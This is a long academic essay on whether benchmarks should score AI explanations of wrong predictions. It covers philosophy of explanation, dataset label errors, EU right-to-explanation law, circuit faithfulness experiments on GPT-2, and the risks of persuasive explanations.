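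Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanans, the statements offered as an explanation, to be true and not just well supported by evidence. If new findings refute an explanans that once had good support, they conclude that it was never a correct explanation.

When NLX-GPT answers that it is summer in a snowy photograph, the account allows an explanation of why the model gave that answer, because it is true that it did, but not of why it is summer, because it isn't. Hempel and Oppenheim give a similar example. To someone in a rowing boat, the part of an oar that is under water looks bent. That it looks bent follows from the law of refraction together with some facts about the oar. One of those facts is that the oar is straight, so there is no explanation of why it is bent.

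The truth condition also makes it harder to credit explanations of wrong answers. "There is dirt all over the seat" cannot explain why NLX-GPT called the toilet unclean, because there was no dirt. "The model detected dirt on the seat" might be true and could be part of an explanation. To count the model's sentence as correct, researchers have to read it as a report about the model and then test whether that report is accurate.

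Other philosophers have challenged Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, and few model explanations would meet all of them. One condition is that the explaining statements include a general law, which a sentence about a toilet seat does not. Hempel and Oppenheim accept that everyday explanations leave such laws out, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put into hot tea. They also hold that a fully adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event beforehand. Simulatability tests similarly check whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, without using the gold label.

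### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

The first premise, that the purpose of an explanation is to justify the answer, does not account for the distinction philosophers draw between justifying and explanatory reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) illustrates it with a man who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes a superstition about how to destroy them. His false belief helps to explain what he is doing but does not justify it. A later entry in the encyclopedia describes justifying reasons as those that a well-informed, impartial observer would judge to favour an action.

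The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of someone who jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief motivated the jump, but nothing actually counted in favour of jumping. If the canal was frozen and the person did not notice, the ice was a good reason not to jump, but it did not influence them. Similarly, the words "facing the camera" in the e-SNLI example were a reason to choose "entailment", but the model that predicted "neutral" apparently did not use them.

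This distinction applies even to a model without beliefs or motives. Camburu and colleagues also built a system in which one network writes an explanation and a second network predicts the label from that explanation alone. For the men in hoods, the first network wrote that standing in a quiet street facing the camera does not mean posing for a picture. The second network predicted "neutral", and the explanation scored 0. The explanation fails to justify the gold label, but because it was the second network's only input, it shows exactly what that network based its prediction on. It does not show how the first network came to write it.

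The first premise is therefore a decision about what explanations are for. Camburu makes this decision openly by defining a correct explanation as correct argumentation for the gold label, and warns readers not to confuse this with a faithful explanation. Under this definition, any explanation for a wrong label is incorrect. The definition suits some uses, such as teaching arithmetic, where a child needs the right total and the right steps and gains nothing from a fluent argument for the wrong total. But it does not follow from the definition that an explanation for a wrong label is unfaithful, or that it would not help someone predict the model's outputs.

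Where the argument does apply, it supports scoring these explanations as zero, whereas Camburu and colleagues dropped them.

### No reference for the model's answer

Another argument for the requirement is that when a model predicts the wrong answer, the human reference explanation supports a different answer, so similarity to that reference is a poor measure of the model's explanation.

This argument is sound for the measures it covers, and e-SNLI provides some evidence for it. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to identify the label from a human explanation, without the two sentences it was about, and the network was right 96.83% of the time on the test set. Human explanations in this dataset therefore nearly always reveal which label they support, so they are a poor standard for judging an explanation of any other label.

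ECQA, the source of FEB's common-sense questions, includes human-written explanations of why the wrong options are wrong. Marasović and colleagues left these out because they wanted explanations of why an answer is right. The refutations also would not work as references for wrong predictions, since the explanation from a model that chose a wrong option would support that option.

The problem affects token F1, IoU, AUPRC, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. It does not affect ratings if raters judge the explanation against the model's own answer. The argument does not apply to comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion curves, tests that tamper with a chain of thought, or simulatability, because none of these uses a human explanation.

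Evidence retrieval is a partial exception. In FEVER and HotpotQA, the sentences that lead to the right answer are the same whatever the system answers, so overlap with the annotators' selection still measures whether the system found them, though not whether they support the answer it gave.

A missing reference is also a reason to leave a score blank rather than enter a zero, because the explanation has not been shown to be bad. Marasović and colleagues therefore need another justification for the zero BERTScores they assigned in FEB, and they cite the e-ViL assumption that explanations of wrong answers are false. However, leaving scores blank is filtered scoring, which can favour models that answer only easy questions correctly.

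Researchers can often use another measure to cover what the score leaves out. Kayser and colleagues report that having people rate one model's explanations on one dataset, with a sample of 300, cost $108 to $117. Rating a similar sample of explanations of wrong answers would presumably add about the same amount.

Another option is to use automatic measures that check an explanation against the image. *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive tool for inspecting model explanations, provides three quality scores for both right and wrong predictions. One of them flags claims that the image does not support. When a model predicted that a black shirt was white, all three scores for its explanation were close to zero, although no rule required low scores for wrong predictions. However, one score is calculated after hiding the answer's words in the explanation, and several participants in the tool's user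 study found that this sometimes left little text to evaluate. This may partly explain the low scores for the shirt.

### Neglecting the task

Kayser and colleagues multiply the explanation score by accuracy so that a model cannot score well by giving a few good explanations while performing poorly on the task. Filtered scoring allows this. Suppose system A answers only 100 of 1,000 questions correctly, but these are easy to explain and its explanations average 0.95. System B answers 900 correctly, and its explanations average 0.75. Filtered scoring ranks A first, whereas scaled scoring gives A 0.095 and B 0.675.

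The filter causes the problem because it excludes 900 of A's explanations from the score. Without it, those explanations would count too, and a few good ones would not be enough for a high score. But if raters judged only how well an explanation supported the system's answer, a system could still neglect its task by giving whichever answer is easiest to defend.

Publishing accuracy next to the explanation score exposes both strategies. If one system has 10% accuracy and an explanation score of 0.95, and another has 90% and 0.75, readers can see that the first performs its task poorly. Kayser and colleagues already report both figures separately, along with their product.

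For faithfulness and simulatability, a penalty can make the result less informative. A program might answer "yes" to every question and explain each time that it always answers "yes". The explanation is completely accurate, and anyone who reads it can predict the program perfectly. On a test where half the correct answers are "yes", scaled scoring would halve the explanation's score, even though nobody could improve the explanation. The program's accuracy of 50% already shows that it is useless.

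The best argument against reporting explanation quality and accuracy separately is that some uses require a single number. Two scores don't give a ranking when one system explains better and the other predicts better, and an automatic procedure for training or selecting models needs a single score to maximise. If developers maximise the explanation score alone, publishing the accuracy afterwards doesn't change which model they trained or selected.

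Even then, instead of using a product, researchers could set a minimum accuracy and compare the explanations of the models that reach it. On VQA-X, a minimum of 70% would exclude RVT, which was 68.6% accurate, while a minimum of 65% would rank it second. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but so is the weight a product gives to accuracy, and a threshold at least leaves the explanation scores unchanged.

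Results from e-SNLI suggest that a system can give better explanations with only a small loss of accuracy. Camburu and colleagues chose the settings of their first model by its accuracy alone. It was 83.96% accurate, and 34.68% of its explanations of correct labels were correct. They also built a system that writes the explanation before the label, and chose its settings for the quality of its text. The best version was 81.71% accurate, 2.25 points lower, but 64.27% of its explanations of correct labels were correct. The two systems also differ in design, so the choice of settings cannot account for the whole change, and each explanation figure comes from only the first 100 test examples.

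Multiplying by accuracy also does not penalize a system for generating explanations without using the image. Kayser and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write explanations from the question and answer alone. Its BERTScore on VQA-X was 85.3, slightly above the 84.6 for PJ-X and 85.2 for FME, which do use the image. If GPT-2 were combined with e-UG's answering component, which is 80.5% accurate, the scaled score would be about 69, compared with about 65 for PJ-X and 64 for FME. This assumes that GPT-2's explanations would score equally well on the questions e-UG answers correctly. The scaled score would be higher despite the missing image because the accuracy comes from a different component than the explanations.

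### Faulty gold labels

Every rule that depends on a correct prediction also depends on correct gold labels. Kayser and colleagues found serious errors in the data they used to build e-SNLI-VE. The labels were originally for pairs of sentences, the first of which was a photo caption. In an earlier dataset, SNLI-VE, the photograph replaced the caption but the label stayed the same. Suppose the caption mentions a woman walking a dog, and the second sentence says that she is wearing a red coat. The right label for the two sentences is "neutral", because the caption does not mention a coat. But if the photograph shows her in a blue coat, the label should change to "contradiction" when the photograph replaces the caption.

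Kayser and colleagues checked 535 examples by hand and found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. A model that used the photograph to answer "contradiction" and explained that the coat is blue would have been marked wrong, so scaled scoring would have given its explanation a zero.

In the same check, they also applied their assumption about wrong answers to human explanations, automatically counting an explanation as bad if its label was wrong. Someone who had seen only the caption would have been right to say that it did not mention a coat, but that explanation became "bad" when the evidence changed.

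The benchmark's test set has more accurate labels than its source, because crowdworkers relabelled the neutral examples in the validation and test sets, changing 39% of them. They did not relabel the "entailment" and "contradiction" examples, for which the dataset's creators had reported error rates below 1%. Kayser and colleagues checked these two classes themselves and found error rates of 9.7% and 8.6% respectively, and they suggest that ambiguity explains part of the difference.

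Ambiguity is common in this task. When three of the researchers independently labelled 100 random examples, all three agreed on 54, two agreed on 45, and all three chose different labels on the last one. Some examples required them to read an emotion from a face, while others depended on taste, such as whether a sign is ugly, or on vague words such as "crowded". Of 18 cases where the researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels, they attributed 12 to ambiguity and 6 to workers' errors. When two answers are defensible, a model can explain its choice well and still get a zero because the label is the other answer.

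Raters cannot easily correct such mistakes, because e-ViL discards the ratings of anyone whose own answer differs from the gold label. This removes careful raters who disagree with a faulty label along with careless ones. It left 34 of the study's 3,600 explanations with no ratings. Marasović and colleagues had to drop a similar check for ECQA because they could not train crowdworkers well enough to pick the most likely of several likely answers.

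In VQA-X, a prediction can also be partly correct. Questions usually have several accepted answers, each worth between a third of a point and a full point, so anyone who excludes explanations for wrong predictions, or scores them zero, has to decide how many points a prediction needs to count as correct.

Faulty labels matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, 50 of which have the wrong gold label, and a model gives the true answer 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The test marks 230 of its answers wrong, of which 190 are real errors and 40 are true answers that contradict a faulty label. About 17% of the penalised explanations are therefore explanations of true answers. For a model that gives the true answer 98% of the time, the test marks 68 answers wrong, and 49 of them, or 72%, are true.

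## The arguments for scoring explanations of wrong predictions

Faulty gold labels distort any score that requires a correct prediction. Some researchers would leave gold labels out of tests of faithfulness even if every label were right. Two other arguments apply more widely. One is that people need explanations most when a model is wrong, and the other is that a method may explain correct predictions well but wrong ones badly.

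### Why faithfulness tests should ignore gold labels

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to use gold labels in faithfulness tests, because it should be possible to interpret wrong predictions "just the same as correct ones". They add that gold labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should do, so using them pushes the test towards measuring plausibility.

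The advice follows from the definition of faithfulness, because a test question's gold label plays no part in producing the prediction. Suppose the model's answer is right but the gold label is wrong, so scaled scoring gives the explanation a zero. If someone later corrects the label, the same explanation can receive full marks. Neither the model nor the explanation has changed, so the explanation is no more faithful than before, and the score must depend on something besides faithfulness.

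This reasoning does not apply to plausibility. A plausibility score is supposed to reflect people's expectations, so gold labels can bring them in without making the score flawed. Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline therefore allows researchers to include or exclude wrong predictions when scoring plausibility.

Filtering out wrong predictions does not change any individual score, because researchers can calculate comprehensiveness without the gold label and use the label only to decide which predictions to average. However, the average then describes the method's faithfulness on correct predictions only. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for limited claims of this kind, since they suggest that a method may be faithful enough to use on some groups of similar inputs and not on others. But users have to be able to recognise the group. They can easily apply a result about short film reviews because they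 can see whether a review is short, whereas to apply a result about correctly classified reviews, they would first have to know which classifications are correct.

The reasons for the guideline do not apply to stratified scoring, which uses gold labels to sort predictions, although the guideline's literal wording would forbid it too. Sorting does not change an explanation's score or leave any explanation out, so ideas about the right answer cannot make an explanation look more faithful than it is.

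A few tests, such as Arcuschin and colleagues' search for illogical steps in solutions to Putnam problems, need correct answers. This exception is reasonable as long as nobody applies the result to explanations of wrong answers.

### Finding the cause of an error

Jacovi and Goldberg list debugging among the uses of explanations. A developer who wants to repair a model usually starts from a wrong prediction. An accurate explanation of the mistake helps the developer find the faulty part, while an invented one misleads them. Scaled scoring gives both explanations zero and filtered scoring drops both, so neither rule can help the developer choose between explanation methods. Even an observer who already knows the right answers and only wants to predict the model's outputs mainly needs to learn where the model goes wrong.

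Zhang, Kang and colleagues took the opposite view in their study of planning software, where they saw nothing to gain from explaining failures. That makes sense for an airline manager who asks what would happen with at most 15 aircraft of one type, because the manager needs a correct plan. But explaining failures can help the programmers who maintain the software. If the system mistakenly turned the limit into a minimum, an explanation that the new plan must have at least 15 of these aircraft would show them what went wrong.

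Explanations of correct predictions can also reveal faults. For example, a heatmap may show that a model recognised a bee by the flower in the image. Developers therefore have reason to study both correct and wrong predictions.

A more serious objection is that explanations of errors may be too unreliable to help. In the FaithCoT-Bench labels, about half of the explanations of wrong answers were unfaithful, so they would often mislead a developer who trusted them all. But if a benchmark excludes these explanations, the developer cannot use it to measure that risk or to find out which method reduces it.

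### Contesting a decision

People affected by an automated decision may also need to find out whether it was wrong. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers cannot detect errors or challenge unfair outcomes without insight into how such decisions are made.

Several provisions of European Union law give people a right to an explanation, and none of them requires the decision to be wrong. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. A second Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice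 what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. An argument that the refusal was sensible would not meet this requirement if the company had reached the assessment in some other way.

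The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data, which resembles a counterfactual simulation test. An explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

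The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the current text in the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the person must also consider that the decision has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These conditions concern the decision's effect on the person, so someone can ask about a refusal that turns out to have been correct. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

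It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. On a plain reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

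Borrowers have a further right under a revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that they can ask for an explanation of an assessment that involved automated processing, give their view and request a review. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, though the Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

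In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about the credit agency SCHUFA's scores and sent the cases back for retrial. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that the right depends on whether the score was decisive in a company's decision about a contract. According to mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026), SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, although the ruling strengthened consumers' position on proof. The law may also change, since a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

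If people had a right to an explanation only when a decision was wrong, they would have to prove the error before receiving the information they need to find it.

These laws regulate companies, not how researchers score explanations. But a benchmark meant to show which methods would serve people who contest decisions has to include wrong decisions. It may be impossible to tell which credit refusals were wrong, because a lender can find out whether someone it accepted repaid the loan, but not whether someone it refused would have. Many of the decisions that people most want to contest therefore have no gold label.

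Another objection is that a faithful explanation may not reveal an error. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany showed that the most popular explanation methods cannot establish whether a decision was wrong. But a faithful explanation can still help if the affected person has information that the model lacks. Suppose a system refuses a loan because its records contain an unpaid bill, which the applicant has in fact paid. The explanation "you have an unpaid bill" does not prove that the refusal was wrong, but the applicant can use a receipt to show the error. An unfaithful explanation that cited a low income would give the applicant nothing to correct, yet scaled scoring would give both explanations zero.

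### Circuits and the errors they miss

A method can explain correct predictions better than wrong ones, so a score based only on correct predictions may not show how well it explains the rest. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found one such method, DeepLIFT, which did well on correctly classified reviews but no better than random words on misclassified ones. Research on circuits provides more detailed evidence.

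A circuit is a small subnetwork that researchers propose as an explanation of how a model does one task. To test it, they leave the circuit unchanged and replace the output of every other part of the model with something uninformative, such as its average over similar inputs. If the circuit still gives the same answers as the full model, it may contain the computation that matters for the task.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. In the main task, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, and the only other option is Courtney, the name that occurs twice. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

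They compared each circuit's choice with the model's choice, and used the gold label only to sort the prompts into two groups:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

A circuit that gives the right name where the model gave the wrong one therefore scores lower on error agreement, because it has failed to explain what the model did.

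A more common score for circuits measures how much the circuit's output favors the right name over the wrong one, on average. Researchers scale it so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit, with everything replaced, scores 0. Because this score depends on which name is right, it is the kind of test that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.

The table shows the results when the researchers replaced the other parts with averages. People worked out the first circuit by hand. It contains 26 of the model's attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Automatic methods found the other three circuits by looking for the most important connections.

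| Circuit | Usual score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduce nearly all of the model's right answers but fewer than half of its wrong ones, while a coin toss between the two names would match about half of the wrong ones. The circuit from Edge Pruning scores highest on the usual measure and matches the fewest of the model's errors. Its score of 1.486 means it favors the right name more strongly than the model does, so it is better suited to the task than to explaining the model.

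The automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's output probabilities, whether or not its answer was correct. However, the model was wrong on only about 1% of the examples used in the search, so a method could find a circuit that matched the model closely on average but not on most of those examples.

Adding more errors to the search helped only partly. On a set of school science questions, 38.4% of the search examples for Gemma 2 2B were errors. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate test on the name task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct predictions fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

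### Restoring the missing parts

A defender of circuits could reply that the mistakes are noise. A good explanation often leaves out minor influences, and a circuit that shows how the model usually finds the right name might be more useful than one that also reproduces every mistake.

To find out whether the errors had systematic causes, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add back to the manual circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors, and penalised size and any substantial loss of correct agreement. It selected 63, which the researchers tested on 26,000 new prompts.

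The model got 225 of these prompts wrong. The manual circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors and the extended one 75.1%, while agreement on correct predictions fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Tilting the manual circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced only 20%, with about the same drop in agreement on correct predictions. The errors therefore had causes that recurred on new prompts, and the manual circuit had left those causes out.

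The same test set shows how an average can hide this. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical rule that always gives the right name but gives no information about the model's mistakes.

| | Manual circuit | Extended circuit | Always the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on the model's 25,775 right answers | 25,605 | 25,499 | 25,775 |
| Matches on the model's 225 wrong answers | 32 | 169 | 0 |
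| Matches on all 26,000 prompts | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |

The manual circuit agrees with the model on 98.6% of all prompts but fails to reproduce 193 of the model's 225 errors. The extended circuit reproduces five times as many errors as the manual one, but its overall agreement is only about 0.1 percentage points higher, and the imaginary rule scores higher than both circuits.

Filtered and scaled scoring would both make the ranking worse by placing the manual circuit above the extended one. Unfiltered scoring puts those two in the right order, but only by a small margin, and it still ranks the imaginary rule first. When a model makes few mistakes, including them in the average reveals little about how well a method explains them. Researchers have to report the scores for mistakes separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

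In the manual circuit, some heads copy a name into the answer, and others make them less likely to copy the repeated one. The extension restores heads that the manual circuit misses, which bring in information from elsewhere in the sentence, including the object that changes hands. This information can weaken the second group's effect, and in the example above it leads the model to answer "Courtney".

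Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on the 137 errors that the extension had recovered. They copied the altered discouraging signal into the manual circuit, which then gave the model's wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object word with information from "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the discouraging signal fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

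The restored heads also change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the later heads less likely to retrieve it. Copying this change alone into the manual circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

A developer who read only the manual circuit would have no reason to suspect that "bone" could affect whether the model answers "Sara" or "Courtney". But the experiments do not show which property of the object word matters. They also cover only one circuit in a small, old model, so other circuits may miss errors for different reasons.

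### Close calls

Errors may be hard to reproduce because a model's top two answers are often almost tied when it is wrong, so even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Correct answers that were nearly tied with another should be hard to reproduce for the same reason, but most correct answers are not that close.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer on which the model's first choice had a similar lead over its second. In some cases, the difference disappeared. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of science questions, a circuit with 2% of the model's connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers paired with the errors.

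In other cases, a large gap remained. On the name task, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the comparable right answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%, a gap of about 40 points instead of 57. Gemma 2 2B's circuits for the easier science questions also had gaps of 15 to 21 points at three sizes.

Close calls therefore account for part of the problem, and in some settings all of it. Where close calls are the cause, researchers could sort predictions by how close they were, which requires no gold label. But filtered scoring would still overstate a circuit's performance on wrong predictions, whether the circuit fails because the model was wrong or because it was unsure.

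A circuit can also reproduce a model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. In one task, a small model reads a Python function and has to supply the next argument name in the description of the function's arguments. It is wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. A circuit found by EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the wrong answers and 65.6% of the right ones, so scoring it only on correct predictions would slightly underestimate how often it matches the model.

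That result depends on how the researchers replaced the rest of the model. With averages, the circuit reproduced the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. With outputs from a single altered prompt, it reproduced 66.3% of each. With constants chosen to match the full model as closely as possible, it reproduced 89.9% of right answers and 60.0% of wrong ones.

A small gap can also be a bad sign. For the manual circuit on the same task, switching from averages to outputs from a single altered prompt reduced the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct predictions fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Readers need the agreement rates for both correct and wrong predictions to tell whether a circuit got better at reproducing errors or worse at reproducing correct predictions.

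High error agreement does not prove that a circuit is faithful either. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing parts with values taken from prompts that the model had got wrong. This raised error agreement on the name task, but shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name raised it at least as much. That shift reproduces many of the model's wrong answers without the computation behind them. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as a test that a good circuit has to pass, but not as sufficient evidence of faithfulness.

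### Whether filtering overestimates quality

The same concern applies to the plausibility of written explanations. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies rated only explanations of correct predictions, to keep the correctness of the answer from confounding the ratings. Citing Wiegreffe and colleagues (2022), they warn that this may overestimate the quality of explanations.

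Their own results suggest that explanations of wrong answers are usually less plausible than explanations of correct ones, so dropping them would raise the average score. They trained a small language model on FEB's four tasks, and annotators rated 350 of its explanations from 1 to 4 for whether they justified the model's answer. An explanation counted as plausible if its average rating was above 2.5. In all four tasks, plausible explanations came with correct answers much more often than implausible ones did.

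Chen and colleagues used this association to improve their models. A program selected answers whose explanations looked plausible, without checking gold labels, and the researchers added those answers to the training data. Accuracy rose by 3.4% to 5.1%, depending on model size, which suggests that plausibility is a useful sign of correctness.

Still, a filtered average is a fair estimate of how plausible the explanations of correct answers are. It is an overestimate only if someone takes it to describe all of the model's explanations. The annotators may also have marked down some explanations because they could tell the answer was wrong, so the true difference in plausibility may be smaller than the difference in ratings.

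The association also has exceptions. In one ECQA question, Danny needs to catch a flight but has stayed on an object made for humans to relax in. The gold label is "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. Chen and colleagues call this explanation plausible despite the wrong answer. In Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' task on logical fallacies, language models tended to write their most persuasive explanations when they were wrong. Filtering out wrong predictions would then make the explanations seem less persuasive than they are, because it would remove the ones most likely to convince someone of a wrong answer.

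## Convincing explanations of wrong answers and the people who read them

NLX-GPT explained one wrong answer with a convincing claim about dirt on the toilet seat and another with a self-defeating claim about snow in summer. A benchmark that requires a correct prediction gives neither explanation any credit. Scoring explanations whether or not the prediction is correct gives the one about dirt a higher plausibility score, even though it is more likely to lead someone to accept a wrong answer.

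Some researchers therefore want the score to instead reward an explanation for being convincing when the prediction is right and for being unconvincing when the prediction is wrong. The claim about snow would then count in the model's favour, and the claim about dirt would count against it.

### What a more convincing method does to errors

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that researchers should stop choosing or training explanation methods for their plausibility. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a more convincing explanation method leads doctors to accept its predictions in an extra 5% of cases. If the method is equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, 10% of the extra acceptances will be errors:

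10% × 5% = 0.5%

In 1,000 cases, doctors would accept 50 more predictions, and 5 of those would be wrong.

The other 45 would be right, so the effect on patients depends on what the doctors would have decided otherwise. The more convincing method produces five more right decisions if they would have been right in 40 of the 50 cases, but three fewer if they would have been right in 48. The paper answers that doctors who accept more predictions indiscriminately can at best match the model working alone, so the explanations would contribute nothing.

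The paper reanalyses a study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours from MRI scans to show that plausibility affects decisions. The neurosurgeons made a first judgement, saw the model's grade with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. With scan difficulty adjusted for, they agreed with the model an estimated 94% of the time when they rated the heatmap above 5, and 77% of the time otherwise.

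The paper attributes this 17-point difference to plausibility. But a doctor who had already chosen the same grade as the model might have rated the heatmap higher because they agreed with the grade. The paper acknowledges that agreement doesn't show whether doctors followed the model or kept to their own view.

The argument also applies to developers who use explanations to find faults. With the classifier that recognises bees by the flower, a developer who chose heatmap methods by plausibility would prefer one that highlighted the bee, and would miss the fault. The paper objects to replacing the heatmap method while the model still relies on the flower, but not to a heatmap that looks better because the model has improved. If developers retrain the classifier to rely on the insect's body, a faithful heatmap will highlight the insect instead.

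### Whether plausibility is independent of correctness

The figure of 0.5% assumes that plausibility is independent of whether the prediction is right. The paper infers this from the definition of plausibility, which compares a model's explanation with a human one, regardless of correctness. But two properties can be defined separately and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Only data can show whether convincing explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

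The same three researchers, Jin, Li and Hamarneh, had already collected such data in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), which tested 16 heatmap methods on a model that graded brain tumours. They scored each heatmap by how much of it lay inside the tumour, with more weight on the types of MRI image that mattered most to the prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores for right and wrong predictions differed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result. A difference in either direction is evidence that plausibility and correctness are not independent. However, the two sets of scores overlapped so much that the researchers did not consider plausibility a reliable warning of errors.

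Written explanations can show a stronger association between plausibility and correctness. In the ZARA study, plausible explanations tended to accompany right answers, but in Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' task on logical fallacies, they seemed to accompany wrong ones.

The harm could be smaller or larger than five wrong acceptances, depending on this association. If a new method mainly made right predictions more convincing, perhaps only one of the 50 extra acceptances would be wrong. If it mainly made wrong predictions more convincing, 20 of them might be wrong.

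The argument holds even without strict independence. An unfiltered average rewards a method for making any explanation more convincing, including explanations of wrong predictions. Filtered and scaled scoring don't reward convincing explanations of wrong predictions, but they don't penalise them either. A developer who chose methods by any of these three scores could increase the number of misleading explanations without lowering the score.

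### Plausible reasons and true ones

The paper also argues from logic. It describes the combination of a wrong conclusion and plausible reasons as "always logically invalid". An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so an argument with true premises and a false conclusion is certainly invalid. But plausible premises can be false. Consider this argument:

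1. There is dirt all over the seat.
2. A toilet with dirt all over the seat is not clean.
3. Therefore, this toilet is not clean.

The argument is valid, and someone who can't see the toilet may find it plausible, but its conclusion is false because its first premise is false. The paper's claim would hold only if "plausible" meant "true", but the paper defines plausibility as similarity to a human explanation.

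Logical validity is also the wrong test for many explanations. Some, like the rain forecaster's, give only strong evidence for a prediction, and a heatmap has no premises or conclusion. The paper could make its point without appealing to logical validity. People expect a good explanation to come with a good decision, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can mislead them.

### An experiment with brain scans

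*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* again uses brain tumour data to test whether choosing methods by plausibility leads to more misleading explanations. Five neural networks that differed only in their random starting values classified tumours as high or low grade, with an average accuracy of 89.5%. Each of sixteen methods then produced heatmaps for the five networks' predictions on 74 scans, 370 predictions in all.

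Plausibility was the share of a heatmap's important features that lay inside the tumour, which human annotators had outlined. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was more than 0.75 higher than the probability the network gave the correct grade. For example, a heatmap with 95% of its important features inside the tumour would count as misleading if the network gave the correct grade a probability of 0.10, because the difference would be 0.85.

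Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations (Spearman correlation 0.84). This is less surprising than it sounds, because all 16 methods explained the same predictions. The probabilities of the correct grade were therefore the same for every method, and only plausibility could change the number of misleading explanations. The more plausible methods could have avoided a higher number only if their advantage in plausibility had been limited to predictions that were right or nearly right, and for most of them it evidently was not.

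The methods also differed in faithfulness. According to the paper, the same tendency appeared among five methods with similar and relatively high faithfulness, but five are too few for a statistical test.

Another problem is that the tumour is relevant evidence for both grades. If a network relies on the tumour but predicts the wrong grade, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tumour. The experiment would count that heatmap as misleading, and a method could avoid this only by highlighting tissue the network had not relied on.

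### Persuasion as an aim

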